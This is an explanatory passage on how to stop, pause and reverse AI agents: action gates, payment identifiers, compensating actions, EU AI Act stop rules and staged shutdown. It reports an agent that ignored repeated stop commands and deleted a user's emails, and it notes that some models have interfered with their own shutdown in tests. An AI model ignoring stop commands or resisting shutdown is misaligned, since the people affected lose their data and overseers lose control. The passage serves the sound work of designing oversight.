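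Sometimes the stop command itself fails. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent to her email and told it to ask before acting. Goldman (2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction to ask first when software condensed its long history, and it kept going despite repeated commands to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and stop it there. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails.

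The model has to interpret a stop command typed into a chat, as it does any other message. Stop functions built into the surrounding software should be more dependable, but they can also fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that their pause, cancel and timeout functions did not reliably prevent further actions. An operator who cancels a task should therefore check what the agent has done since.

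Khan's remedy is to route every action on the outside world through a single gate, which is a separate program. While the agent is paused, the gate holds its actions until a person decides on them, and discards any the person rejects. It blocks all actions after a cancellation and detects repeated ones when the agent resumes. In Khan's tests, the gate added about a millisecond to each action.

The gate is a bounded controller, so it works whatever the model computes, but only if the agent can't bypass it. A designer can help ensure this by giving only the gate the passwords for email, banking and databases. The gate can't take back an action it has already let through, and if it breaks down, all the agents behind it stop at once. A sudden stop is harmless for agents that write newsletters but could be serious for agents that run a hospital's ventilation.

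### A payment interrupted halfway

In an example adapted from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to renew a customer's subscription for £1,200 by charging the customer's card, extending the subscription in the company's database and emailing a receipt. An operator stops the agent partway through.

| Last thing the agent did | State of the world | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
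| Prepared the charge | Nothing has changed | Start again or drop the task |
| Sent the charge, received no reply | The customer may or may not have paid | Find out before charging again |
| Received confirmation of the charge | The customer has paid and received nothing | Extend the subscription or refund the money |
| Extended the subscription | Only the receipt is missing | Send the receipt |

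The missing reply is the hardest case, because the agent can't tell from its own records whether the charge went through. If there is a 90% chance that it did, charging again overcharges the customer by an average of £1,080, while extending the subscription without charging again leaves the company short by an average of £120.

A unique identifier lets the agent resume without guessing whether the charge went through. The agent labels the charge "renewal 4471", stores that label before sending anything, and uses it again when it resumes. If the payment service has already handled renewal 4471, it returns the first result. Otherwise it makes the charge, so the customer pays the £1,200 only once in either case.

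In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software computes the identifier from selected details of the request and stores it for 24 hours by default. If an operator pauses the agent on Friday and resumes it on Monday, the service no longer recognises the identifier and charges the card again. If the identifier depends only on the customer and the amount, a customer who wants two identical subscriptions on the same day gets only one. The service can avoid the first problem by storing identifiers for longer than any likely pause, and using an order number avoids the second.

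Sah and colleagues tested identifiers with two small language models when confirmations went missing. With simple retries, the agents recovered correctly in 40% of subscription renewals and 65% of wire transfers, compared with every case when they used identifiers. But only three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised identifiers, and across all 12 the success rate rose from 43% to 53%, which could be due to chance. Identifiers also did little for tasks interrupted between steps, because they prevent a repeated charge but don't extend the subscription.

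### Reversing what an agent has done

Within a single database, software can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The company can't include the card network in such a group, so the designer instead pairs each step with a compensating action, a new step that counteracts the completed one. After a failure, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For the renewal, it would first withdraw the extension and then refund the £1,200. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

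A refund returns the money but not the overdraft fee that the charge may have caused, and a correction can't make someone forget an email. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that a service's reply include any limits on undoing an action, such as a deadline. The earliest deadline then applies to the whole task. If the company can refund the card for 30 days but withdraw the subscription for only 14, the renewal is fully reversible for 14 days.

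Some actions can't be usefully reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of deleting account archives, and argues that an interface should clearly mark such steps instead of offering an "undo" button that can't work.

In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database must first save its contents so that another script can restore it. External emails and payments have no such script, so the system delays them until agents whose work takes priority have finished. The same principle suggests that, for the renewal, the agent should extend the subscription before charging the card. A stop between the two steps would then leave only a database entry for the company to reverse.

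These precautions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any way to roll back.

### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Providers must do this "as appropriate and proportionate".

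A button that only cuts the power would not satisfy this rule where losing power is dangerous. The Article doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to work one out for each system. The Article also allows intervention and requires only what is proportionate, so a design could slow or restrict a system before stopping it.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed it.

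| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Separate laws cover machinery and aircraft. The Commission must add matching requirements for AI to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. An agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not cover the renewal example.

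### Full stops, staged shutdown and reduced operation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) has separate requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops in machinery. During an operational stop, the motors can stay powered to hold the machine in position. Even an emergency stop does not always mean cutting the power at once. European Commission guidance calls for the quickest possible stop "without creating any further risks", and a heavy saw blade may stop sooner if its motor brakes it before the power goes off.

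Reduced operation keeps essential functions going. An agent might still read messages and draft replies but not send them. At Chernobyl, some protection signals lowered the reactor's power instead of shutting it down, according to *Emergency Protection of the Reactor*. But less activity is not always safer. At 200 MW, about 6% of full power, the reactor was much harder to control than in normal operation. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the rules should have banned running it for long below 700 MW. A reduced mode therefore needs its own safety analysis and tests.

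A staged shutdown of a group of agents could go like this:

1. The agents accept no new tasks.
2. They finish or reverse the tasks in progress, within a time limit.
3. The gate closes, and nothing more gets out.
4. The operator ends the programs and checks the gate's records for unfinished work.

Whether to wait in the second stage depends on the harm the agents do in the meantime. Let $h$ be the cost of that harm per minute, $r$ the number of tasks they finish per minute, and $c$ the cost of clearing up one unfinished task. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

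$$h < rc$$

Suppose 60 tasks are in progress, the agents finish 10 a minute, and each unfinished task costs £20 to clear up. Stopping immediately costs £1,200, while letting the agents finish takes six minutes. If the fault does £50 of damage a minute, waiting costs £300 and is cheaper than stopping. If it does £1,000 a minute, waiting costs £6,000, and the operator should stop the agents immediately. The same applies to an agent that is deleting someone's emails, because letting it finish would delete more of them.

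The last two stages should not depend on the agents' cooperation, because some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. This applies to homeostatic agents too, even if they have less reason to resist shutdown.
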